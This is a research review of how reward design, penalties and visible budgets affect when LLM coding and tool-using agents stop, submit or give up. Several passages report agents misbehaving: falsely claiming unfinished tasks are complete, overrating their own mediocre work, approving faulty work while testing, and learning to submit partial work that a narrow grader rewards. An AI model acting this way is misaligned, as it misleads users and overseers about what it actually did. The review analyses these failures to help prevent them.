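A penalty for wrong submissions makes checking more valuable. The agent whose patch had a 60% chance of passing and who faced a 5% risk of interruption needed a gain of 3.2 percentage points to justify a one-turn check when interrupted attempts scored 0. With λ = 1, submitting the patch unchecked gives an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and each percentage point of improvement adds 0.02 instead of 0.01, so the check is worthwhile if it raises the chance of passing by about half a percentage point.

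The penalty alone does not teach an agent to admit failure promptly. If its patch has a 30% chance of passing, submitting has an expected reward of −0.4, while admitting failure and running into the cap both score 0. The agent has no reason to admit failure on turn 5 rather than work aimlessly for 35 more turns, unless each turn reduces its reward or admitting failure scores slightly more than running into the cap.

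A more serious hazard is that the model may stop submitting altogether. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies models that earn 1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for refusing. Suppose λ is 1 and the model would answer 30% of all questions correctly. It would average −0.4 per question if it answered everything and 0 if it refused everything. The best policy is to answer only when it has more than a 50% chance of being right, but early in training the easiest improvement may be to refuse more often regardless of the question.

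Developers often add a KL anchor, a penalty for moving away from the original model, but Che and colleagues show why it can fail to stop this drift. If P is the probability of answering, the update to the model's tendency to answer contains the factor P(1 − P), the same kind of factor as in the formula for stopping and continuing. This factor scales both the reward's influence and the anchor's pull, so both weaken as P approaches 0. Meanwhile the average reward climbs from −0.4 towards 0, and the training curve looks like steady improvement.

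The collapse happens only if answering every question would lose points on average. The questions must also share part of the mechanism that decides whether to answer, because a model that could adjust this decision separately for each question would keep answering the easy ones. In Che and colleagues' experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model took fewer than ten training steps to stop answering questions that it could still solve. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model recovered later. The proof does not cover ordinary language models, in which answers and refusals share parameters throughout, so the evidence that the collapse occurs in real systems comes mainly from these small experiments.

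Dividing by the standard deviation can also remove the effect of the penalty's size. Suppose the model refuses in seven of eight attempts and answers in one. The answer's advantage is √7, or about +2.65, if it is right and about −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty was 1 point or 10. When answers are this rare, training therefore pushes the model to answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%, even if the developer set λ = 4.5 to make the threshold 82%.

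Che and colleagues propose making the model always answer and state its confidence c. The model earns a reward for being correct, plus

1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This score is highest on average when c equals the true chance of being right. The developer can then withhold answers below a chosen confidence at deployment. In their experiments, this raised the share of questions answered, the accuracy and the quality of the confidence estimates together. A coding agent could likewise hand in every patch with a probability attached. But these experiments do not show how such a rule affects an agent that can also raise its confidence by working longer.

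### The effect of rewarding admissions

A reward for admitting failure gives the agent a reason to be honest even without a penalty, but it also rewards the agent for abandoning hard tasks. Suppose this reward, a, is 0.2, and the DeepChem agent has no patch on turn 5. Its next test has a 20% chance of revealing the cause of the bug. If it does, the agent has a 75% chance of fixing the bug; otherwise it has no chance. If the agent keeps working and always submits something, its expected reward is 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15. Quitting earns 0.2, so training favours quitting on a task that the agent would solve about one time in seven.

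A more flexible agent that ran the test and quit only if the test revealed nothing would have an expected reward of 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.2 = 0.31, which is better than quitting at once. So the hazard is greatest for an agent that has not yet learned to admit failure late in an attempt, because whether training reinforces quitting early depends on what the agent currently does when it continues.

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, analyse this kind of decision for models that write out solutions to mathematics problems. They let a model quit at any point for a fixed reward, and stop it when its estimated chance of success falls below that reward. A small network estimates this chance from the model's internal activity. The weaker of their two models solved 16% of the OlympiadBench competition problems. When the rule stopped 90% of its attempts, 64% of the remaining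 answers were correct, compared with 34% under simpler rules. They note that their rule can do worse than deciding later if unpromising attempts sometimes recover. They call this the option value of waiting, which in the DeepChem example is the difference between 0.31 and 0.2.

Step costs add to the risk that an agent gives up early. Suppose the agent can tell at the end whether it has succeeded, and admits failure if it hasn't. If 20 more turns cost 0.01 each and admitting failure earns nothing, continuing is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 20%. If admitting failure earns a = 0.2, the chance must be above 25%, and if a = 0.5, above 40%. The agent also loses a if it reaches the cap before it can report failure, which gives it another reason to report early.

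As with a tiny step cost, making the reward *a* for admitting failure very small does not remove the problem on hard tasks, where every attempt in a group often fails. If seven of eight attempts submit wrong patches and one admits failure, the admission gets an advantage of about +2.65, whether its reward is 0.2 or 0.01.

*To Answer or to Abstain* sets the reward for refusing question by question. The reward starts at 1 − p*, where p* is an estimate of the agent's chance of answering correctly, so attempting an answer has the higher expected reward only if p* is above one half. If the agent refuses too often across a batch, the method lowers the reward for refusing, to as little as −1, and if it refuses too rarely, the method raises the reward. This can prevent the agent from learning to refuse almost every question. But on a question that the agent almost never solves, the starting reward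 for refusing is still close to the reward for a correct answer, so the agent has little incentive to explore.

A developer who measures only false claims of success would miss this damage, because an agent that always gives up never claims success. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, therefore pairs its tasks to measure both failing to abstain and abstaining unnecessarily.

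### Predicting failure within a budget

A reward for admitting failure would do less harm if the agent received it only for attempts that could not succeed. To use such a reward well, the agent has to recognise these attempts while they are still running.

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) test whether models can do this. They record complete attempts by five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, to solve a box-pushing puzzle, answer web-style search questions, fix software issues and manage a simulated warehouse. They then show each model its own attempt up to a given turn, with the budget and the amount already used. The model must predict a range for the tokens or other resources it still needs, or answer "impossible".

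The models usually overestimated their chances. On attempts that eventually failed, they still answered that success was feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Even so, ending each attempt at the first "impossible" would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used on failed attempts, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Instant saved the most but wrongly answered "impossible" at 6.6% of the points tested in successful attempts, compared with 2.2% for Claude Opus 4.7, which saved the least.

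"Impossible" here means that an attempt does not succeed within the budget. Under a budget of 2,500 tokens, an attempt that would fix the bug after 3,000 counts as impossible, as does one that would never fix it. For software issues, Lin and colleagues used a median budget specific to each model's set of attempts. If this is the median number of tokens those attempts used, about half of them exceeded it and counted as impossible, including any that eventually succeeded. Their result therefore supports stopping when the budget is a real constraint. An agent trained on the same labels could learn to abandon slow but solvable tasks, and would then do so even for a user with a larger budget.

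Lin and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to make these predictions for the puzzle, and their results show that training can favor a small, easy reward over a larger, harder one. A correct "impossible" earned 0.2. If success was possible, a range containing the true number of tokens earned up to 1.8, with more for narrower ranges. They chose these weights to discourage the model from always answering "impossible". Reinforcement learning from the original model still collapsed, and the model either answered "impossible" every time or produced output in an invalid format.

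A rough calculation shows why the model collapsed into always answering "impossible". Half of the training examples were impossible, so always giving that answer earns 0.1 on average. The original model's ranges contained the true number only 10.5% of the time. If a successful range is half as wide as the true number, it earns 0.9, so always giving a range earns 0.5 × 0.105 × 0.9, or about 0.05. Giving ranges would earn more only if the model predicted better. When Lin and colleagues trained it on correct examples before reinforcement learning, its accuracy at telling possible from impossible rose from 25.5% to about 90%, and suitable versions of that model did not collapse. This model judged recorded attempts, but an agent that earns 0.2 for giving up on a bug could also learn to always give up before it has learned to fix any.

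### Predicting failure from final outcomes

Using the final test result as the label avoids treating every expensive success as a failure. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses this label for a separate monitor and leaves the coding agent unchanged. The monitor consists of several copies of a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. After the agent's fifth tool call, and after every third call from then on, the monitor reads the last three commands and their results and estimates the chance that the attempt will fail. If the estimate reaches a threshold, the monitor ends the attempt. Liang and colleagues set the threshold to stop at most 5% of successful attempts in a calibration set.

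The monitor's predictions were useful but weak. When GPT-5.6 Luna was the agent, the monitor rated a failing attempt as more likely to fail than a successful one of similar cost about 62% of the time, against 50% for random guessing. On 425 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, it preserved 99.0% of the successes but stopped only 5.0% of the failures. The cost per solved task, including the cost of the monitor, fell by 4.5%.

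On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with costlier tasks, the same threshold stopped far more attempts. The cost per solved task fell by 24.2%, but the monitor stopped 40 of the 144 attempts that would have succeeded (27.8%) and only 30 of the 69 that would have failed. This may be because successful attempts took more steps on this benchmark, which gave the monitor more chances to make a mistake.

Cost per solved task can fall even when the user is worse off. By Liang and colleagues' figures, the 213 attempts would have cost about $23 without the monitor. The monitor saved roughly $10.60 but lost 40 solutions, a saving of about 27 cents per lost solution. It therefore ended attempts too soon for users who value a working fix at more than that.

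Two attempts from SWE-bench Verified show how hard it is to judge whether an agent will fail. In an attempt at a scikit-learn issue, the agent spent several turns trying to recover a broken terminal. At step 20, the monitor estimated the chance of failure at 0.955 and would have ended the attempt, but the agent went on to fix the issue. In an attempt on SymPy, the agent reported that its local tests passed and that it was ready to finish. The monitor's estimate never rose above 0.550, but the patch failed the final test.

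Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels don't prove a failed attempt was beyond recovery. Every window from a failed attempt is labeled "abort", even if the agent was close to a fix at that point. The agents were also limited to 100 turns and two hours, and some failed attempts might have succeeded with higher limits. The labels record what the agent did next, and an agent trained to persist or to change its approach might have done something else.

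### Partial checks and proof before stopping

The SymPy agent's local tests covered less than the final test. If the grader used in training also covers only part of a task, it rewards the agent for stopping once that part works. Suppose a bug report asks for two repairs, and the hidden test checks only the first. The agent has a patch for the first repair that passes 90% of the time, so submitting now has an expected reward of 0.90. If work on the second repair carries a 5% chance of breaking the patch or running out of turns, continuing lowers the expected reward to 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.86. Training therefore favours submitting half the work. A penalty for failed submissions does not help, because the half-finished patch usually passes. If the test required both repairs, submitting now would earn 0.

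*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) measured how much an incomplete check can let through. Its method, Evidence-Carrying Termination, lets an agent declare a task complete only if it supplies proof. A trusted specification lists the answers the task requires and the calculations the agent may use. The agent must link each answer to results recorded from its tools, and a program checks the links and repeats the calculations. For example, if the agent reports a total, the program adds up the recorded figures again. If any check fails, the agent must continue.

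In one test, Liu took 36 synthetic data tasks and removed one required answer from each proposed solution. The full method rejected all 36 solutions, but without the check that every required answer was present, it accepted them all. The test measured what a faulty checker accepts. Given the rewards, an agent trained against that checker would learn to stop after the checked part, but Liu did not train one, so the experiment does not demonstrate this.

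Liu then let agents act on the decisions, running each of 22 tasks three times from a finished state and three times from an unfinished one. From the unfinished states, Evidence-Carrying Termination stopped prematurely in 0 of 66 runs, compared with 40 of 66 for an existing controller that uses a critic to judge whether the work is done. A language model that read the whole transcript stopped prematurely in 18 runs, but it also rejected finished work in 21 of 66 runs. Evidence-Carrying Termination never rejected finished work, though it used about 0.9 more decision turns per run and about 4,650 more tokens than the controller.

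Preventing a premature stop did not usually lead to a finished task. Across finished and unfinished starting states, the method completed 97 of 132 runs with proper support and the controller completed 92. Both accepted all 66 finished starting states, so the method completed 31 runs from unfinished states and the controller completed 26. The method prevented 40 premature stops but gained only five completed tasks. In the other 35 runs, the agent did not finish within its limit of four decisions and three extra tool calls.

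The design favours the method somewhat, because many of the faults that Liu introduced are ones the method checks for. The tasks are also synthetic, and one model did all the planning. For a coding agent, a program can confirm that a claimed test run took place, but it cannot determine from the transcript whether the tests cover everything the user asked for. If the specification omits a requirement, the agent can prove its work complete and still stop too soon.

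A failed check also isn't evidence about whether the agent should give up. Liu treats it only as a reason to continue, and requires a separate rule for declaring an agent stuck. In his experiment every unfinished state was recoverable by design, so he knew that stopping there was premature. A developer who trains agents on real bugs doesn't know which unfinished attempts are recoverable, but could estimate how many are by letting a random sample of abandoned attempts continue and counting how many succeed. This would take extra computation, but it would separate slow attempts from hopeless ones more directly than a budget or the outcome of a single run.

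## Telling the agent how much budget remains

Showing an agent its limit can help it choose when to stop. In the earlier example, where the cap was hidden and varied, showing the agent the cap would have raised its success rate from 0.70 to about 0.81. The simplest way to do this is to have the harness print how many turns, tokens or minutes remain.

The developer also has to vary the limit during training. If every attempt has 40 turns, the agent can learn to submit around turn 38 from the length of its transcript and ignore the stated budget. If some attempts have 20 turns and others 80, the agent has to use the stated budget to decide whether to submit or run another test, because the transcript can be the same in both cases.

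In group-relative training, all attempts in a group should have the same limit. Suppose four attempts at the DeepChem bug have a limit of 5 turns and fail, while four others in the same group have a limit of 40 turns and succeed. The group's mean reward and standard deviation are both 0.5, so every action in the short attempts gets an advantage of −1. Training would then discourage a sensible search on turn 2 because of a limit the agent did not choose.

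### Agents that depend on a generous limit

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters under one generous turn limit, then tested them with fewer turns. In FrozenLake, the agent has up to 70 turns to reach a goal on a grid. In DeepCoder-MT, it has up to 10 turns to write a program, read the test results and revise it. The other two tasks are BFCL, which tests tool use, and InterCode-SQL, which involves database queries.

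Zhu and colleagues measure success with Pass@(K,T), the probability that at least one of K independent attempts succeeds when each can last at most T turns. They credit the metric to Zhai and colleagues, and mostly keep K at 8 while varying T. With eight attempts, the score is much higher than the success rate of a single attempt. For example, an agent that solves a task once in twenty attempts would score about 34%.

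The table shows this measure, in percent, for the smaller model. "Full budget" means ordinary group-relative training in which every attempt had the maximum number of turns. BudgetMix, Zhu and colleagues' method, varies the turn limit.

| Task and training | 25% of the turns | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, untrained | 30.3 | 49.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| FrozenLake, full budget | 28.7 | 55.1 | 68.1 | 72.4 |
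| FrozenLake, BudgetMix | 37.6 | 61.1 | 72.0 | 73.5 |
| DeepCoder-MT, untrained | 34.0 | 43.5 | 47.3 | 48.3 |
| DeepCoder-MT, full budget | 29.2 | 48.0 | 56.0 | 59.0 |
| DeepCoder-MT, BudgetMix | 38.1 | 54.3 | 60.5 | 61.2 |

The model trained at full budget clearly beat the untrained model when given all its turns, but with a quarter of them it did slightly worse on FrozenLake and nearly five points worse on DeepCoder-MT. At this smaller budget, it scored below the untrained model in seven of the eight comparisons across four tasks and two model sizes, and tied in the eighth. The largest loss was on DeepCoder-MT, where the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 42.8% to 31.5%.

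The models failed some tasks that could be solved within the turn limit. In DeepCoder-MT and InterCode-SQL, every turn is a complete submission, so a perfect agent could succeed on its first turn. For FrozenLake, Zhu and colleagues calculated the shortest path on each map and found that both models scored well below what the limit allowed.

A better explanation is that training taught the agents to recover from mistakes more than to avoid them. Zhu and colleagues put the trained and untrained models in the same intermediate states and scored 16 next actions from each. The trained model's actions were better on average in only 46.8% of the DeepCoder-MT states and 42.8% of the FrozenLake states, but after a deliberately introduced error, it did better in 67.3% and 65.7% of states. When both models continued from the same error states, the trained one solved 38.5% of the DeepCoder-MT cases,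 compared with 22.9% for the untrained one.

With a generous turn cap, an outcome reward does not penalize an agent for using extra turns to recover from mistakes. A program that passes on turn 9 gets the same reward as one that passes on turn 1, so training puts little pressure on the agent to write a good first draft. During full-budget training on DeepCoder-MT, the average reward for a whole attempt rose by 0.331 while the average quality of single actions fell by 0.097. The agents had learned to rely on later turns, which they would not have if a user set a tighter limit.

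### Varying the limit during training

BudgetMix changes only the limits. For each task, it lists ten budgets, from 10% to 100% of the maximum, and draws one at random for each group of 16 attempts. On FrozenLake, the budgets are 7, 14, 21 and so on, up to 70 turns. The prompt gives the total number of turns, the number used and the number left. An attempt that uses all its turns without succeeding scores 0.

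The PPO version of BudgetMix treats reaching the limit as a termination, because the limit is now a visible part of the task. The GiGPO version gives credit to single actions by comparing the actions taken in the same state across different attempts. It treats two states as the same only if the remaining budget also matches, much as a time-aware agent keeps separate values for different times.

BudgetMix beat full-budget training by an average of 7.5 points with a quarter of the turns, 5.3 with half, 4.0 with three quarters and about 1.3 with all of them. These averages are over the two models, the four tasks and three training algorithms. With all the turns, BudgetMix did better in 22 of the 24 comparisons and lost the other two by no more than 0.3 points.

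The agents trained at full budget saw the same counter of remaining turns in their prompts, in training and in testing. Seeing the counter was therefore not enough to make them adapt, and the gain came from varying the limit. Zhu and colleagues did not test varying the limit without showing it to the agent.

GiGPO, which assigns finer-grained credit, helped in one environment. When trained at full budget and tested with a quarter of the turns, it scored 38.4% on FrozenLake, compared with 30.3% for the untrained model. On DeepCoder-MT it scored 28.8%, below the untrained model's 34.0%. Zhu and colleagues explain that states rarely recur in programming tasks, so the algorithm has few comparable actions to learn from.

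#### What this says about premature stopping

After training with short budgets, the agents' success at the full limit hardly ever fell. It should have fallen if the training had taught them to stop early even when they had plenty of turns. This is some evidence that a stated limit can teach an agent to work quickly when turns are scarce without making it quit early when it has plenty.

The evidence is indirect because the experiments measure success, not the decision to stop. An agent that declares a wrong answer finished on turn 3 and one that works until its turns run out both count as failures. Pass@8 obscures this difference further because it counts a task as solved even if seven of the eight attempts end in a false completion. A user who runs the agent once on that task would probably receive a false claim.

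Deciding when to stop is also easier in these tasks. In DeepCoder-MT, the agent sees which tests its program fails and can try again, while the DeepChem agent has to submit without seeing the final test result.

### Rewarding success within a stated budget

Tom A. Lamb and colleagues compared ways of penalising an agent that exceeds its budget. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where an agent writes Python code to carry out tasks in simulated apps. The budget was a number of steps, tool calls or tokens, and the harness reported the amount left after every turn. They also used BabyAI, a gridworld described in text. Their agents adapted to budgets they had not seen in training.

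Telling untrained models their budget did not work well. The untrained 9-billion-parameter model solved 37% of the AppWorld tasks within a 36-step budget, and the smaller model solved 19%. Other agents saw varying budgets during training but got the same reward whether or not they stayed within them. They solved more tasks than the untrained models but used about the same amount whatever budget the prompt stated. The budget therefore has to affect the reward as well as vary during training.

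Agents trained with such a reward generally used more steps and tokens when the budget was larger, especially on hard tasks. In one set of runs, training budgets ranged from 10 to 29 steps, but the 9-billion-parameter model's success on a harder set of AppWorld tasks kept rising when the stated budget exceeded 29. Unlike the hypothetical agent that learned to submit by turn 38, this model had not simply learned to finish by a fixed step.

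The agents also did more in each step. With 10 steps, several budget-trained agents made about 1.9 tool calls per step, compared with 1.5 or 1.6 when they had 32 steps. The agents whose reward ignored the budget made about one call per step. In a BabyAI example with a budget of seven turns, an agent put a seven-move walk into a single turn and completed the task in four.

#### What happens when the agent overspends

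BudgetMix stops each attempt at its budget limit. Lamb and colleagues compared a similar rule, Trunc, with Gate, which lets the attempt continue past the limit but gives it a reward of 0 whatever the outcome. Averaged over all tests, Trunc scored 7.56 percentage points below the best method at each budget, and Gate scored 3.33 points below. Gate keeps the turns after the limit in the training data, and they get a negative advantage if another attempt in the group succeeds within budget. Trunc produces no such turns, so the agent can't learn from what happens after it overspends. Gate takes more compute because the harness generates the extra turns.

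A harsher rule, Gate-Neg, gives −1 to any attempt that exceeds its budget, even a successful one. The earlier example of one more check shows how this could encourage early stopping. Suppose the agent has a patch with a 60% chance of passing, and a check carries a 5% risk of exceeding a token budget because the agent cannot predict exactly how much it will write. If q is the present chance of passing and h the risk, the check is worthwhile only if it raises the chance by more than

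h(1 + q) / (1 − h) = 0.05 × 1.6 / 0.95 ≈ 0.084.

The threshold was 0.032 when an interrupted attempt scored 0. With the negative score, an agent with no patch also risks losing a point if it continues, while stopping within budget loses it nothing. If each further try carries the same 5% risk of interruption, trying again is worthwhile only if the chance of success, given that the try finishes within budget, is above about 5.3%. The harsher rule therefore encourages agents to give up as well as to submit hastily.

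Agents trained with Gate-Neg generally stayed within budget most often, but their task success was 6.00 points below the best method's, a gap nearly twice as large as Gate's. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes agents hesitant near the limit, but they did not test this by looking at how the attempts ended.

Their measure of compliance cannot resolve this either, because it counts every attempt that ends within budget. An agent that called the finish action on its first step would comply perfectly, so a developer who selects agents for compliance alone could select for premature stopping.

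Most of the comparisons also rest on one training run per method. Two more runs of one of the weaker methods differed by about ten points at some budgets, so small differences between the rewards are not reliable. The gap between Trunc and Gate is an average over eight settings, but it could still partly reflect chance.

#### Gradually longer limits

A developer can lengthen the limit in stages instead of drawing it at random. Golubev and colleagues, for example, trained with a cap of 40 turns and then 80. *BudgetThinker*, which Lamb and colleagues describe among earlier work, trains on a curriculum of token budgets and inserts signals showing how much budget remains while the model writes.

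Short limits at the start reduce the compute each attempt needs and reward an agent for using its first turns well. But the agent may lose this habit if the last stage uses only the full limit, because the quality of individual actions fell during Zhu and colleagues' full-budget training. BudgetMix avoids this by using all ten budgets until the end. Neither group compared a random mixture with a gradual schedule, so it is unknown which works better.

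#### Budgets in minutes

An agent that is told how many minutes remain still has to predict how long its next command will take. *Timely Machine*, by Ma and colleagues, is about awareness of time, and Zhu and colleagues cite it when discussing strict limits at deployment. Lamb and colleagues leave budgets with unpredictable costs, such as delays, to future work.

### Showing the budget without further training

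Prompting alone can still help a capable model. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a Budget Tracker to existing agents without training them. After each tool result, the tracker prints how many calls the agent has used and how many remain. The paper sets the budget in tool calls because these determine how much outside information an agent can gather. It also cites *Thinking vs. Doing*, by Shen and colleagues, for the point that longer reasoning alone does not always make agents more successful.

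Without the tracker, search agents often stopped with most of their budget unused. On BrowseComp, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.8 searches with a limit of 30 and 14.2 with a limit of 100. With a limit of 50, it used all its searches in fewer than 1% of attempts. Liu and colleagues say that the agent stopped because it believed its answer was good enough or because it was stuck.

The agent stopped too early in at least some cases. When the harness prompted it to keep searching after each proposed answer, accuracy rose before levelling off. Adding the tracker raised accuracy further. In the main comparison, where the agent had 100 searches and 100 page visits, the tracker alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6%.

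A larger system, BATS, adds a planner and a separate check of each proposed answer. The check compares the answer with every condition in the question, and BATS then accepts the answer, continues or tries another approach. BATS scored 18.7% on BrowseComp when it stopped at the first answer that passed this check. It scored 24.6% when it used the remaining budget for new attempts and then chose among the answers, so it was often better to continue after an answer had passed.

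The full BATS system cost about $1.10 per question, compared with about 10 cents for the ordinary agent, which scored 12.6%. Over 100 questions, a user would pay about $100 more for 12 additional correct answers, or a little over $8 each. By that measure, stopping early was a mistake only for users who valued a correct answer at more than that amount. The planner and the checks also contributed to the gain, so the calculation does not isolate the value of longer searches.

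An agent that can see its remaining budget may still fail to plan around it, because it has to estimate how much the remaining work will take. Liu and colleagues observe that models often underestimate how much they will use, and the models that Lin and colleagues tested overestimated their chances of success even when they could see the budget.

### Whether a visible limit causes hurried endings

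Seeing the limit might make an agent stop too soon. An agent that reads "12 turns remaining" could skip a useful test and submit, even though the test needs only two turns. Some Claude models have rushed like this near their context limit. If the tracker generally had this effect, agents with it should make fewer tool calls than agents without it, which we can roughly check using Liu and colleagues' figures.

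| Task and limit on tool calls | Calls without tracker | Calls with tracker | Success without tracker | Success with tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, 10 of each kind | 8.5 | 9.6 | 10.3% | 12.8% |
| τ²-bench, 10 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 47.8% | 55.5% |
| τ²-bench, 30 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 59.0% | 61.4% |
| τ²-bench, 50 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 59.0% | 63.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 50 | 46.0 | 45.7 | 36.8% | 55.4% |
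| SWE-bench Verified, 70 | 53.6 | 55.1 | 63.0% | 70.0% |

Calls fell clearly in only one of the six comparisons, the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench with a limit of 10, where success also rose. With higher limits, agents with the tracker made slightly more calls. These averages don't support the idea that a visible budget generally makes agents work less.

The coding result is the most relevant to the DeepChem agent. With a limit of 50 calls, the tracker raised the share of solved issues by 18.6 percentage points, while the number of calls barely changed. The agents averaged about 46 calls, so most attempts came close to the limit. The most likely explanation for the gain is that agents without the tracker often reached the cap before submitting a working patch, while those with it finished in time. Liu and colleagues do not report how many attempts ended each way.

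An agent should finish quickly when a real limit is about to end its attempt. It finishes too early if it starts to wrap up long before it has to, or if the limit is not final because the user would allow more turns or the harness could compact the history.

Liu and colleagues' prompt could encourage the first of these mistakes, because it includes advice for different stages of the budget as well as the numbers. When less than 30% remains, the advice to a search agent is to make one focused search and either verify a single critical fact or finalise its answer. With a budget of 10 searches, fewer than three are left at that point, but with a budget of 100 there are almost 30, far more than an agent needs to write down an answer. Few attempts on BrowseComp used that much of their budget, so the effect would barely change the average number of calls.

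An agent under a tight limit may also act as often as before but check its work less, which a count of calls would not show. Lamb and colleagues' prompt told agents to save budget by combining independent tool calls in one step. It also told them to write small pieces of code and make sure everything worked before any irreversible change. In BabyAI, an agent that sends seven moves at once gets no new view of the grid until it has made all of them.

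None of the three studies measures hurried endings directly. Zhu and colleagues and Lamb and colleagues show the counter to every agent, so neither study has a comparison without it. Lamb and colleagues also do not test the parts of the prompt separately. Liu and colleagues compare agents with and without the tracker, but the tracker includes both the number and the advice.

To test directly whether stating the remaining turns affects premature stopping, an experimenter could pause many attempts when the agent has an untested patch. The experimenter would copy each attempt, changing only the stated number of remaining turns (for example 5, 30 or no number), and record how often the agent submits. Each copy that submitted with 30 turns stated would then continue from the same point, to see whether more work improved the patch. If agents often submitted with 30 turns left and the continued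 copies passed more often than the submitted patches, the visible limit would not have prevented premature stopping. If agents also submitted more often with 30 turns stated than with no number, the visible limit would have contributed to premature stopping.

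## Early stopping seen in deployed agents and its possible causes

Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes something close to this test. Cognition had rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its engineers noticed that the model summarised its progress and hurried to finish its fixes as it approached its context limit. It also took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it judged that it was near the limit, even if it had plenty of room. The engineers called this "context anxiety".

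The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were very precise. An instruction at the start of the prompt did not stop it from wrapping up early, so the engineers repeated the instruction at the end. They also found, unexpectedly, that the model worked normally when they switched on a window of one million tokens but let it use only 200,000.

The remedy suggests that the model was reacting to its estimate of how much context it had left. However, Cognition gives no rates of early stopping before or after the change, and the company was adjusting its prompts at the same time. The hurried endings appeared even though the model was better overall, with the rebuilt Devin scoring 12% higher on Cognition's own tests.

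Anthropic saw the same behaviour in its own harness for long coding tasks. Compaction freed space in the context window but did not solve the problem. The engineers had to use context resets, in which the harness clears the window and starts a new agent with a written handoff from the old one. The resets worked but made each run slower and more expensive.

When Anthropic moved to Claude Opus 4.5, the behaviour largely disappeared and the engineers dropped the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* makes the stronger claim that the behaviour was gone when the company ran Opus 4.5 in the same harness. Neither account gives figures for how often the behaviour occurred. If the harness was the same, the difference came from the model, but Anthropic does not say what it changed in training.

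Opus 4.5 could still hand over unfinished work. When Anthropic asked it to build a program for making 2D video games, it worked alone and produced an application in which the characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to the controls. A larger harness, in which a second agent clicked through the application and reported faults, produced a playable game at more than 20 times the cost. The engineer who ran the comparison found that agents tend to praise their own work even when it is plainly mediocre. Claude was also a poor tester at first, because it would find a real fault and then reason that the work should be approved anyway. An agent that overrates its work can stop too soon even when it has plenty of its budget left.

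### Finishing with work still to do

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) measured how often agents stop before a task is complete. It tested 14 models on 47 simulated cases of patient advocacy, which means helping a patient obtain care that a clinician has recommended. In one of the real cases behind the benchmark, a patient with two kinds of public insurance needs a new walker. The advocate has to find out which plan pays, get a prescription and order the walker, with the patient's permission wherever it is required.

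Each model attempted every case three times, with a limit of 150 actions. Of the 1,974 runs, 1,053 did not reach all the required outcomes. In 744 of these (71%), the agent called the finish action while required work remained, and in 219 it reached the limit. Only 3% of the early finishes contained no operations, so the agents had usually started the work.

Under this scoring, the agents had no reason to stop early. They could see how many actions remained, and an agent that used all 150 could still call finish once. An incomplete case would fail anyway, so further actions could only help. If the agents had learned in training to submit before a cut-off, they were applying that habit where it had no benefit.

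The models behaved very differently in the same harness, with the same prompt and tools, so the differences come from the models. Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged 46 steps per case, and all 87 of its incomplete runs ended before the limit. Inkling used all 150 actions in 54% of its runs, and Muse Spark 1.2 did so in 33%.

Reviewers who could not see the grades found 717 final summaries that clearly claimed the case was complete. The claim was false in 233 of them, or about 22% of the incomplete runs. Another 34% of all summaries mixed finished and unfinished work. The first two reviewers agreed only moderately, so the boundary between these groups is uncertain. Claude Opus 5 was right in 88% of its clear claims of completion, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 30%.

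Vasudevan and colleagues conclude that agents fail to finish mainly because they cannot find the route to the required outcomes. They gave two models a verified route through each case and measured how often the models reached every required outcome without breaking a rule, such as one requiring consent. With the route, Gemini 3.7 Flash's success rate rose from 29.8% to 91.5%, and Muse Spark's rose from 44.0% to 97.2%.

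This shows that both models can carry out a plan when they have one, but it doesn't explain why they stopped searching. Being given the route would help both an agent that could never have found it and one that gave up with 100 actions left. The route also shows the agent what work remains, whereas an ordinary agent never sees the list of required outcomes and may finish because it doesn't know that anything is missing. To separate these explanations, the harness could refuse the first finish call, return a message that required work is unfinished, and let the agent use its remaining actions. If many of these agents then completed their cases, they had stopped too soon. A similar prompt to keep searching raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on BrowseComp, as described earlier.

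#### Research agents that stop at the first stage

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 800 runs in which agents tried to carry out a whole research project, from a hypothesis to a written report. In one run, the model qwen3.7-max wrote a hypothesis and described how to test it, then announced that it was stopping and was ready for the next instruction. It stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds without running an experiment, and it scored 0.

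Nothing had gone wrong in this run before the agent stopped. It seems to have treated an unattended task as a conversation, where it would be reasonable to hand back to the user after the first stage. In another run, the same model started a forecasting job in the background and asked the user what to focus on next, but no user was there and the harness shut down the job. Claude Sonnet 5 lost a run in a similar way when it started training a model and ended its turn, expecting the harness to resume it later. These agents may have been willing to do more work but misunderstood what would happen when they ended their turn.

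A judging agent found premature termination in 129 of the 800 runs (16.1%). Fei and colleagues define it as giving up at the first sign of difficulty, and treat it as one of their less reliable categories because it depends on a judgement about the agent's reasoning. All the runs had fixed limits on time and tokens, and Fei and colleagues cannot rule out that pressure from these limits contributed to the early stopping.

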